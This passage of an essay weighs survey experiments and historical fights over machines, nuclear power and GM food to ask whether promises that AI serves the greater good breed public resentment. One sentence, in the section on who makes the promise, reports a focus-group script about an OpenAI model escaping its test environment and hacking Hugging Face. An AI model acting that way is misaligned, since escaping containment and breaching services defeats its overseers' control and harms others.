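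In another task, participants chose which of two leaders would control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money. Only about 21% chose the leader who would harm some to help more. When the leaders disagreed about helping foreigners, participants split evenly between them, so the impartial leader no longer had an advantage. This task is the less reliable of the two measures because the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants for failing a comprehension check.

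These results suggest that OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity should increase trust, or at least not reduce it, because it resembles sending medicine wherever it does the most good. The White House's promise to win the AI race for Americans is closer to the position of the leader who put citizens first. Participants rated such leaders as less trustworthy, but half still preferred them in the vote.

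When Altman says that whole classes of jobs will disappear but the world will be much richer, he sounds more like the leader who would reopen the economy. Everett and colleagues didn't test a leader who talked about both accepting harm to some people and caring about everyone equally, as AI executives do. But accepting harm made about three times as much difference to trust as caring about everyone equally, which suggests that talk of lost jobs would outweigh talk of helping humanity.

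Applying the ventilator experiment to job losses from AI is only a guess, because losing a job is very different from losing a ventilator, and the leaders in the experiment had no shares in the companies that made the ventilators. The experiment also didn't include a leader who stayed silent, so it can't show that appealing to the greater good is worse than saying nothing.

### Nobody asked the listener

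Promoters often say that AI is coming regardless of what anyone wants. Altman began his 2025 essay by saying "the takeoff has started". Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stopped, others would soon build the same thing, and that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that many AI researchers justify their own work in the same way.

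Amodei may be right, but his claim fits badly with an appeal to the greater good. AI's benefits would be a reason to choose it, but he has told people they don't have a choice. People who hear both arguments may feel that he wants their approval but doesn't need it.

Sun also asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old about the future they consider inevitable, and almost all of them had none. Because they expected people without a stake to lose their economic power, some had taken jobs at AI companies partly to own shares, an option an ordinary 17-year-old doesn't have.

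If people resent having no choice, even those who expect to gain from AI should feel some resentment. Giving them a vote should reduce it, even if the same people get the money. The November votes on data centers don't fit this explanation very well, because people voted heavily against the buildings, but measures that would have given them more say over new projects got only about half the vote.

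Claims that AI is inevitable could also reduce resentment. Someone who is convinced she can't stop AI may give up and learn to use it. She is more likely to get angry if she can still do something about it, such as going to a council meeting about a data center. So an executive who tells a town just before the council votes that its data center is inevitable may provoke more opposition than one who says the same about AI as a whole.

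Promoters of AI don't always insist that its development is inevitable. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary, which assumes that it can be slowed.

### Earlier promises

Amodei thinks the public's distrust goes back decades, and he doesn't blame himself or any other AI executive for it. But in August 2026 he conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Ma. He thought people would dismiss an advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer as deceptive, because they already suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Nathaniel Persily's explanation in The Atlantic is that Americans judge AI by the last 20 years of technology. If he is right, AI companies are also being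 blamed for promises that social media companies made.

Amodei hasn't broken his promise about cancer, because he expected the cures five to ten years after the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought might come as early as 2026. But most people have probably heard the promise without the timetable. The timetable isn't very reassuring either. He expects the job losses within one to five years of his 2025 warning, so many people would lose their jobs years before they could benefit from the cures.

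If unkept promises cause resentment, that resentment should grow as the promises accumulate and fall when companies keep one. Pew's surveys offer little support for this. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026, while companies kept making promises. People aged 50 to 64 have heard more promises about technology than people in their twenties, yet the older group became less concerned. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, not companies' promises, so people may have grown tired of the promises without becoming more worried about AI.

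### The promoters' reply

Promoters can reply that the benefits are real and that keeping quiet about them would mislead people. A voter deciding whether to support a ban on AI needs to know what she would give up. Amodei argued in 2024 that fear can't motivate people for long without hope, and that somebody has to describe a future worth working towards. In 2026 he said he would avoid empty promises until his company had results to show, and would be honest about the risks in the meantime.

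A ban on AI would also sacrifice some people for the sake of others. If AI could find a drug ten years sooner, a ban would protect some people's jobs but let patients die during those ten years. These patients are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them in advance, whereas a bookkeeper knows her own job is at risk. A politician who talks only about the bookkeeper is also leaving out some of the people who would be harmed.

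This is a good reason to talk about the benefits, but not to leave out the costs. A mayor could tell the 70 workers in the imaginary town that AI will make the town 19% richer, that their own pay will fall by $15,000, and whether the council has passed a tax to make up the difference. An AI company can't pass a tax, but it can promise its own money or lower prices, and let people check whether it keeps its word.

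Amodei thinks "actually curing cancer" would win people over in a way advertising can't. A cure would show that he meant what he said, and it would be very hard to resent. But it wouldn't replace the salary of a bookkeeper who lost her job to AI, and if she lost her health insurance too, she might not be able to afford the cure.

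## Does the greater-good message backfire when it is tested?

Studies have not found clear backfire from telling people that AI serves the greater good, though people have several plausible reasons to resent the message. In the largest experiment on such messages, an optimistic speech about AI made people slightly less likely to want politicians to intervene. But none of these studies reproduced the years of such promises that many Americans had heard from well-known billionaires by 2026.

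### An optimistic speech in three countries

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech.

In the optimistic speech, the politician said that automation and AI would raise productivity, create jobs and free workers from routine tasks, "increasing opportunities for everyone", and promised not to let "misplaced fears" stop technological progress. This is almost pure greater-good framing, since the politician mentioned no one who would lose out. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains concentrated in the hands of "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the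 politician called the future uncertain, listed both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons in their own words. They also said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows the difference from these figures, in percentage points, for people who read each speech.

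| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

If the optimistic speech had no effect, a difference of at least 2.6 points would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The researchers also ran a cruder test, which gave a figure of nearly 10% but tends to miss real differences in yes-or-no answers. With either test, there was no sign of backfire, which would have been a rise in the demand for intervention.

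The question about intervention is an imperfect measure of opposition to AI. The optimistic politician promised to promote AI, so someone who agreed might have said yes, politicians should intervene, and meant that they should subsidise it. The petitions are a better guide. The optimistic speech made people 2.3 points less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, but no more willing to sign the optimistic one. It seems to have calmed some potential opponents without recruiting any supporters. (Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on the website, and Battiston and colleagues couldn't match those signatures to the speeches.)

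The speech persuaded the people we might have expected it to annoy, those who already thought AI was bad for workers. Before reading anything, all participants wrote down what they thought automation and AI were doing to jobs, and 37% gave pessimistic answers. This group accounted for the whole fall in demand for intervention.

People who read the optimistic speech became slightly more supportive of regulating AI and social media or breaking up big tech companies, but this may not mean the message backfired. The other two speeches had a similar effect, and the optimistic speech also raised support for education and for tax credits for innovation. People could choose as many of nine policies as they liked, so perhaps reading any speech about AI made them choose more.

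The optimistic speech worked best in the United States, where it reduced demand for intervention by 5.7 points and willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 5.2. In Germany it reduced demand for intervention by 2.4 points, which could be chance, and in Italy it made almost no difference. The researchers found no significant differences between countries overall, so the ranking deserves little weight. Still, if Americans were especially quick to resent such promises, we would expect the opposite pattern.

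About a third of the people who began the survey didn't finish it. Some quit when they reached the required questions about the speech they had read. If the optimistic speech had infuriated people, a few of the angriest might have left without being counted. But the people who stayed were similar across the three speeches, so the optimistic one doesn't seem to have driven away a particular kind of reader.

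When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the speeches no longer had a detectable effect on the policies they wanted. A single optimistic speech evidently does little lasting good for AI's reputation, and might do little lasting harm if it irritates people.

Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicians had little to gain from making AI an issue, because speeches about it changed people's opinions but didn't move them to act. Two years later, American campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ads that mentioned data centers. The experiment may have missed AI's potential as a campaign issue because the politician in it talked about the economy in general and not about a particular building people could oppose. That is also a reason to be cautious about the experiment's reassuring result.

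### Vague trade-offs and specific ones

If people resent promoters for leaving out who loses, telling them should help, but an earlier experiment on automation suggests that the effect depends on how much detail they get. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to judge a manufacturer that had introduced a new technology to raise productivity.

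One group read a news article that described only the lost jobs and wages. Another read a general account in which some workers would lose jobs, others would gain them, and prices might fall. The third group saw four tables of randomly varied numbers. In the British version, for example, an assembly worker's pay could fall from £20,000 to £13,000, while a data scientist's could rise from £60,000 to £90,000.

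Participants rated how fair the company's decision was, and the average was 3.23 among those who read only about the costs. It was 0.45 higher among those who read the general account, but only 0.14 higher among those who saw specific numbers. Despite these higher ratings, neither version changed what people wanted the government to do. Magistro and colleagues asked about eight policies, such as retraining workers and taxing automation, and no average moved by more than 0.07 on a five-point scale.

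This experiment can't show whether the general account would backfire, because the people in the comparison group had just read bad news. The account may have made automation seem fairer than it would to someone who had read nothing, or it may only have offset some of the effect of the bad news. The account also included the fact that some workers would lose their jobs, so it was less one-sided than a typical promise that AI will benefit everyone.

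The researchers suggest that specific numbers helped less because people who read a vague account imagined larger gains than the tables offered on average. Some of the tables described poor bargains, with many jobs lost and no fall in prices. When prices fell by 20% or 50%, people were much more likely to call the decision fair. A company might therefore gain by giving specific numbers only when it has a good bargain to offer.

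Another possibility is that the tables, unlike the general account, identified low-skilled workers as the losers and high-skilled workers as the likely winners. Magistro and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, because people reacted no more strongly to changes in the number of low-skilled jobs than in the number of high-skilled ones. But low-skilled workers lost jobs in every table, so the experiment measured how people react when more or fewer of these workers lose their jobs, not how they react to learning that these workers will be the losers. To test that, the researchers could have shown another group the same total job losses and gains without saying whose jobs they were.

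Either explanation is awkward for people who want AI companies to be more candid about who loses out. In this experiment, a vague account of the benefits and drawbacks won more approval than a precise one, though candour may still be right and may earn trust over several years.

People may be more responsive to messages about their own jobs. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh gave American workers information about the probability of losing a job and found that it changed the taxes and government handouts they wanted. In an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, described by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of AI doing the most common task in their occupation. The videos changed their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), which draws on a survey of more than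 9,000 workers in nine countries, reports that the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' view of automation. Promising people money may therefore persuade them even when promising benefits to society doesn't.

### Does it matter who makes the promise?

To test whether people distrust a promise because the speaker stands to profit, researchers must present the same promise from different speakers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some participants read that AI could help the environment, for instance by making buildings more energy-efficient. Others read about the electricity AI uses, and a control group read neither. The researchers attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist.

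On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read the positive text rated AI's effect on the environment 20.5 points higher than the control group did. The negative text lowered the rating by 29.4 points. Whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. But neither would get rich from AI, so we can't infer much from this result about how people would react to the same text from an AI company.

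The positive text had no detectable effect on how people rated AI's expected impact on humanity, while the negative text lowered that rating by 10.5 points. Good news about one use of AI may improve people's opinion of only that use, while bad news may lower their opinion of AI in general. That would help explain why promises of medical cures haven't made the public much fonder of AI, even if those promises don't backfire. However, as Brodeur and colleagues point out, the positive text was mostly about buildings and the negative one was about AI in general, so the texts' different subjects may explain the difference in their effects.

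In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans using real quotations from AI's promoters and critics, without naming the speakers. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that wants states to remain free to regulate AI. When Sam Altman said that AI would speed up science and that "the future can be vastly better than the present", 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. When David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called for cutting red tape to help American companies win, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed.

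People were least impressed by the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created and described developing it as "a moral obligation". Thirty-two percent agreed with him and 31% disagreed, while 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man and serves to install a rich and powerful elite.

Respondents didn't know who had said what, so dislike of Andreessen can't explain his low score. Perhaps people will accept that AI has benefits but object to being told they have a duty to support it. Each quotation made several claims, though, and people may have objected to a different one. Toscano and Stone also measured only agreement, so we don't know whether Altman's words made anyone like AI more or less. Showing half of the respondents the names would have tested whether people think worse of a promise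 when they know it comes from Altman.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the closest thing to a test that names AI executives. In July and August 2026, Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In the first script, they heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

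For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This script was much more persuasive, but Engagious also rewrote other parts, so we can't credit the whole improvement to removing the executives. The first script had also used the executives to argue that AI was dangerous, so the comparison doesn't measure how people respond to their promises of benefits. Someone who ignores Altman's warning might still like his promise of a cure, or might dislike it even more.

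The groups also heard an optimistic script, and they didn't believe many of its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy. Their doubts are compatible with the Annenberg survey, in which 57% expected AI to help medical research, because a person can expect that help and still doubt that AI will bring about miracles. Disbelief would make such a script useless to an AI company, but it doesn't mean that the script backfired.

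### Attacks on billionaires

Campaigners have also tested messages against the industry. In Britain, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 for their report *UK Compass*. They asked whether people would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support business and engineers to drive growth. Most people (63.5%) chose to rein in billionaires, while 27.1% chose growth. Among people who intended to vote for the left-wing Greens, 90% chose to rein in billionaires, as did 55% of those who intended to vote for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party.

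*UK Compass* overstates its case when it calls this the only frame it tested that bridges the divide between Green and Reform voters. It also found that 85% of Britons wanted stronger laws on AI, and that voters moving to each party shared this demand. The choice about billionaires, as quoted, didn't mention AI, so it may show only that many people on the left and right dislike billionaires. We would expect that if hostility to AI grew out of an older distrust of elites.

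In the United States, Blue Rose Research tested similar attacks and found that they added only 0.6 points of support for candidates for governor, compared with 1.9 for a promise of human oversight. Its slides don't give a margin of error or the number of people who saw each message, so small differences between the messages may be due to chance.

The British and American results are compatible, because Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights measured agreement while Blue Rose measured change. A voter who has long resented billionaires will readily agree that someone should rein them in, but hearing a candidate say so may not change her vote, because she already believed it.

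Blue Rose tested one message that resembled a greater-good argument, in which a candidate promised to use AI to improve warnings of extreme weather and protect lives and homes. Its result was among the weakest in the deck, but it still raised support by 0.4 points.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also found that inequality was a fairly weak theme. They work for the Seismic Foundation and other organisations that want the public to demand action on AI risks. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, which each asked which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least. Everyone saw each message about three times, compared with different messages each time.

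Messages about jobs and children did best, while people were more likely to reject those about inequality, mental health and human extinction. Messages about inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34. Making people choose between messages gives a clear ranking, but a message can rank first without changing anyone's mind. All 18 messages were about AI's risks, so Trippenbach and colleagues' results don't show how people would have reacted to a promise of benefits. They do suggest that parents are more likely to act because they fear for their children than because a few people are getting rich.

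Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights did test a more hopeful message, which described Britain becoming a leader in trusted AI through innovation and growth. It was one of five recordings about AI policy that they played to people. Ten seconds in, it had the highest score of the five, at 62.5 out of 100. When people rated the recordings again after hearing them in full, it came last, at 67.1, while a message about protecting artists' copyright scored 75.4.

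*UK Compass* overstates its findings when it says that support for the innovation message "collapses on reflection". Among a group it calls Alarmed Populists, who are very worried about AI and have little trust in government, the score fell only three points, from 64 to 61, and the two scores came from different measures. Among Market Optimists it rose from 65 to 75, so the message did divide people. Green voters, who supposedly disliked the message, gave it 59.3, in the upper half of the scale. People found a hopeful message less persuasive than a specific complaint with a remedy, but these results don't show that it made them more hostile to AI.

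### The race with China

Trump and other opponents of strict regulation argue that it would let China overtake the United States. This argument appeals to the greater good of the nation, but many voters aren't convinced. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research ran in April 2026. When forced to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

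In a Change Research survey a year earlier, a majority wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and to slow China's progress. Voters seem to value winning the race, but not enough to give up safety rules for it. These results don't show that mentioning China is useless or harmful, because support for stricter rules might have been much higher if the question had left China out. In that case, the China argument would have persuaded many people, though not a majority. To find out, Swartz would need to ask a second group the same question without mentioning China.

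*UK Compass* reports an experiment that did include such a group. The researchers asked a random third of their sample how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. They asked another third how important it was to do so "before China does", and the rest how important it was to do so rather than rely on American technology.

| Answer | No rival mentioned | China mentioned | United States mentioned |
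| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely important | 25% | 32% | 34% |
| Very important | 28% | 23% | 29% |
| Not very important at all | 7% | 10% | 5% |

Mentioning China made more people call British AI extremely important, but it also raised the share who dismissed it from 7% to 10%. That rise is probably more than chance, since each group contained over 900 people. It is the best evidence in these tests that a greater-good argument can make some people less supportive. Even so, more people moved towards the argument than away from it, and the question was about Britain having its own AI, not about whether AI is a good thing.

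The researchers also conclude that mentioning the wrong rival to the wrong audience "backfires". Among 2024 Green voters, 39% thought British AI was extremely or very important when the question mentioned no rival, compared with 31% when it mentioned China. But only about 6% of the sample had voted Green, which leaves roughly 55 people in each group, so chance could easily produce an eight-point gap.

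### An experiment that would settle it

Most of the experiments with a proper comparison group took place before anger at data centers grew in 2026. The timing may matter less than it seems, since Pew found about as much general concern about AI in 2024 as in 2026. But someone who read an optimistic speech in 2024 probably had no reason to connect it with their electricity bill or a data center being built nearby. The messages also came from an invented politician, a scientist, a journalist or nobody in particular, and these sources are easier to forgive than a billionaire.

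Verasight (2026) found that 48% of Republicans supported a proposal to transfer stock in AI companies even when it was tied to Bernie Sanders. Researchers could similarly test an executive's promise by attaching a real executive's name to it. They could recruit Americans who live near a proposed data center and randomly assign each of them to read one of six short texts.

| Speaker | Unrelated text | Promise | Promise with details |
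| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | His views on education | AI will cure diseases and make the country richer | The same promise, plus who will gain and who will pay |
| A hospital doctor | Her views on education | The same promise | The same promise and details |

Everyone would then say whether they supported the data center and whether they would sign a petition against it. Some people may become hostile as soon as they see Altman's name, so the researchers could compare responses to his promise with responses to the texts about his views on education. This would separate the effect of the promise from people's reaction to Altman himself.

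If the greater-good claim is right, people who read Altman's promise will oppose the data center more than people who read his views on education. The doctor's promise should also increase opposition if people resent being sacrificed for others, but not if they only distrust a speaker who stands to profit. The versions with details would show whether people are annoyed because the promise leaves out the losers, though the experiment by Magistro and colleagues suggests that mentioning the losers could make them more opposed.

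As a rough rule, each group needs 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d² people, where p is the share who oppose the data center and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. If half are opposed and the difference is five percentage points, each group needs 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,600 people. All six groups would need 9,600 people, fewer than Battiston and colleagues surveyed, though that many would be harder to find near proposed data centers. Showing that Altman's promise raises opposition five points more than the doctor's does would take about twice as many people, because that comparison combines the chance variation in four groups instead of two.

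To test whether resentment builds up, the researchers could send some people a new promise every week for six months and others messages on unrelated subjects. They would need to record who dropped out, because if more people quit after reading about cures than after reading about education, the results from those who remained would overstate the promises' popularity.

Even this would measure survey answers, not votes. A developer facing a local ballot on its data center could learn more by mailing a leaflet about AI's benefits to a randomly chosen half of the precincts and comparing the results with the other half. It would have good reason to try, since the leaflet might be losing it votes. The experiment would need many precincts, far enough apart that neighbours didn't pass the leaflet between them, so it would work better in a large county than in a village like Lordstown.

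## What do fights over machines, nuclear power and GM crops show?

Promoters of earlier technologies also promised that everyone would gain, and some of the people who heard them fought back for years. These conflicts may show resentment that survey experiments are too short to capture. But there is no way to observe how people would have reacted without those promises, and famous fights are a biased sample because few people write about technologies that met no resistance. The table therefore includes in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which alarmed people at first but later gained their acceptance.

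| Conflict | Who gained | Who paid | Who decided | What promoters promised | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luddites, England, 1811–1816 | Mill owners, buyers of cheap cloth | Skilled textile workers | Employers and Parliament | Cheaper goods and more jobs | Troops crushed the revolt and the machines spread |
| Swing riots, England, 1830–1832 | Farmers and landowners | Farm labourers | Farmers | Cheaper goods and more jobs | Troops crushed the revolt, but threshing machines retreated |
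| Nuclear power, Austria, 1978 | Utilities and electricity users | Anyone an accident might reach | The government, then voters | Abundant energy | Voters stopped a finished plant |
| GM food, Europe, 1996–1999 | Seed companies and farmers | Shoppers, if it proved unsafe | Companies and regulators, then supermarkets | Food for the hungry | Shops withdrew it and governments stopped approvals |
| IVF, from 1978 | Couples who couldn't conceive | Mostly the same couples | The couples and their doctors | A baby | Wide acceptance |

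### What the Luddites asked for

The Luddites, skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North, acted in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They started in Nottinghamshire, where knitters made stockings on the stocking frame, a machine invented more than two centuries earlier. The knitters objected to how employers used it. Some employers were cutting pay, hiring people who had served no apprenticeship, and making shoddy stockings from pieces of wide cloth. The knitters broke about 1,000 frames in the first year, but often spared those of employers who paid the customary rate.

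In Yorkshire the machine itself threatened the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming it with heavy hand shears. A shearing frame could replace several of them. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that, before the violence, some had suggested introducing the machines gradually, or taxing machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard to support men looking for work. Amodei's proposal to tax the winners from AI has much the same purpose.

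Parliament responded by making frame breaking a capital crime in 1812, despite a speech against the bill by the poet Lord Byron. That summer the Commons passed a bill to regulate the stocking trade, but the Lords rejected it. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in January 1813 it hanged 17 men at York for crimes that included a mill owner's murder. Some of the Nottinghamshire knitters won better pay, but the croppers failed to stop the machines. According to figures Thompson quotes, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, by which time about a third of the croppers had no work.

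Historians disagree about whether the Luddites wanted to stop the machines or to bargain with their owners. Eric Hobsbawm argued in a 1952 essay that much machine breaking was "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal, and breaking a frame put pressure on an employer much as a strike would. Others, such as Adrian Randall, who studied woollen workers in the west of England, have found real hostility to particular machines.

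Hobsbawm's account fits Nottinghamshire well, because the frame-breakers there spared the frames of employers who paid properly, which people who hated the machine itself wouldn't have done. It fits Yorkshire less well, because no agreement on wages could save a cropper's job once a machine did the work. But the croppers had proposed a tax and a slower introduction of the machines, and some of them would probably have accepted terms if anyone in power had offered them. That is a reason not to assume that everyone who now wants to ban AI would refuse a settlement.

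### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines, and the unrest spread across much of England. The rioters signed threatening letters with an invented name, "Captain Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) describes more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers in winter, when there was little other work.

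Caprettini and Voth searched newspapers and farm surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one. This doesn't prove that the machines caused riots, because farmers may have bought more of them where people were already poor and angry, or may have been afraid to buy them there.

To get around this problem, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil between parishes. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil therefore got more machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. These parishes also had more riots in 1830, though not in earlier decades. From this pattern, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

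The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so at that rate machines would have caused 0.40 riots per parish, more than took place. The margin of error runs from about three riots per machine to ten. At the low end, machines would account for about 60% of the riots, which is easier to believe and would still make them a major cause.

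Machines weren't the only cause of the riots. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, because someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry. Enclosure was part of the reason. Landowners had fenced off the commons where labourers used to graze animals. Machines were more strongly associated with riots where landowners had enclosed more land.

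The association was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive, but it matters for the unfairness claim. Farmers near the towns presumably kept the savings from their machines just as farmers elsewhere did, and labourers there may have resented this equally. But those labourers could leave for factory jobs, which seems to have made them much less likely to riot.

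The appeal to the common good came afterwards. In 1831 the Society for the Diffusion of Useful Knowledge, a reforming publisher, told working men in *The Results of Machinery* that machines meant cheaper goods and more employment. This was true in the long run, but a labourer who read the book at 40 might not have lived to see much of the benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%.

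The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out. But the labourers got part of what they wanted. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged theirs the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because many farmers didn't bring the threshing machines back. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. They left this finding out of the published abstract, so it deserves less weight.

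### Nuclear power and dread

Governments made the grandest promises about nuclear power before most people had any experience of it. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed using atomic energy to help farming and medicine and to bring abundant electricity to places that lacked it. The next year Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that people's children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", though historians still argue over whether he meant ordinary reactors or nuclear fusion. But in 1957 Congress capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear any costs above the cap.

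The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues investigated why nuclear power frightened the public so much more than it frightened experts. In work that Slovic summarised in the journal *Science* in 1987, people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The public expected nuclear power to kill very few people in a normal year, but they were thinking of the worst year when they ranked it.

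Slovic also looked for ratings that rose and fell together, and called one cluster of them "dread risk". A technology scored high on it if people thought its risks were dreadful, deadly, potentially catastrophic, outside their control and unfairly distributed. Nuclear power had one of the highest scores. Because people who rated a technology's risks as unfairly distributed usually rated them as deadly and uncontrollable too, the ratings can't show that unfairness contributed to the opposition, which dread alone might explain.

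In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start up a finished nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. The government had organised public debates on nuclear energy in 1976 and 1977, hoping to inform and reassure people, but the public saw experts contradict one another. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, then called the referendum and hinted that he might resign if he lost. On November 5, 50.5% voted against the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and it never opened.

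Some conservatives who didn't object to nuclear power voted no to get rid of Kreisky, and the vote was so close that they may have decided the result. Living farther from the plant didn't make people more supportive of it. Lower Austria, where it stood, narrowly voted yes. In Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, 84% voted no after a long campaign against a reactor that Switzerland planned to build just over the border. Kreisky stayed in office, and six months later his party won its largest ever majority. Like the Republicans who opposed data centers in 2026 and voted Republican anyway, many Austrians evidently opposed the plant but still supported the politicians behind it.

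Some AI advocates treat nuclear power as a warning. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) argues that public anxiety and hasty political decisions after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima contributed to decades of stagnation in nuclear power, and that moratoriums on data centers risk repeating the mistake. The institute's largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle builds AI data centers.

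The argument is partly right, since accidents did turn many people against nuclear power. But Austria voted before all three accidents, and American orders for new reactors had collapsed by 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Public fear probably added to those costs by bringing stricter rules and delays, but reactors would have been expensive without it.

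### Food that shoppers hadn't asked for

Genetically modified (GM) food reached Europe in bulk in 1996 with a soya bean from the American company Monsanto. The plant survives Roundup, a weedkiller Monsanto also sold. Arthur (1998), in *It's hard to swallow*, put its yield at 7% above ordinary soya's. Farmers gained from this and Monsanto sold more seed and weedkiller, but shoppers got the same food as before. They also couldn't easily avoid the new soya, because American farmers and processors mixed it with the ordinary kind, and soya went into about 60% of processed food in Britain.

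The timing was terrible because in March 1996 the British government had admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people through beef, after years of telling the public that beef was safe.

The best evidence on what people objected to in GM food comes from Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*. In 1998 and 1999 they held 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants repeatedly asked why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit and who had decided to develop it. They thought biotechnology companies and food manufacturers got the benefits while consumers and the environment bore the risks. They also complained that nobody had told them about GM food or given them a real choice. Complaints of both distributive and procedural unfairness came up even in countries where the public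 controversy was mild.

Many promoters blamed this distrust on BSE, as if BSE were just bad luck. The participants saw it as an example of how companies and regulators normally behave. They didn't demand risk-free food, but they were suspicious of officials who denied being uncertain. They thought environmental groups exaggerated, but were glad that somebody was asking awkward questions.

*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reports that among people with clear and consistent views on GM food, the share opposed rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. Among everyone surveyed, opposition rose only from 20% to 24%, while support fell further, from 32% to 21%. The rest gave mixed answers or none.

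Europeans largely accepted the same technique in medicine. In 1999, only 13% of people with clear views opposed using modified bacteria to make drugs such as insulin. Gaskell thinks people tolerate risk when they see a use for the product. Marris and colleagues found that the way people take medicines also mattered. A patient chooses to take a medicine, hears about its side effects from a doctor, and is usually the person who benefits if it works. However, many participants didn't know that GM medicines were already on sale, so part of this approval was untested.

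One GM food, a tomato purée sold by two British supermarket chains from 1996, was clearly labelled as GM and cheaper by weight than the ordinary kind. It sold well until the wider controversy drove it off the shelves in 1999. A lower price and a free choice seem to have been enough for shoppers at first, although it is unclear which mattered more.

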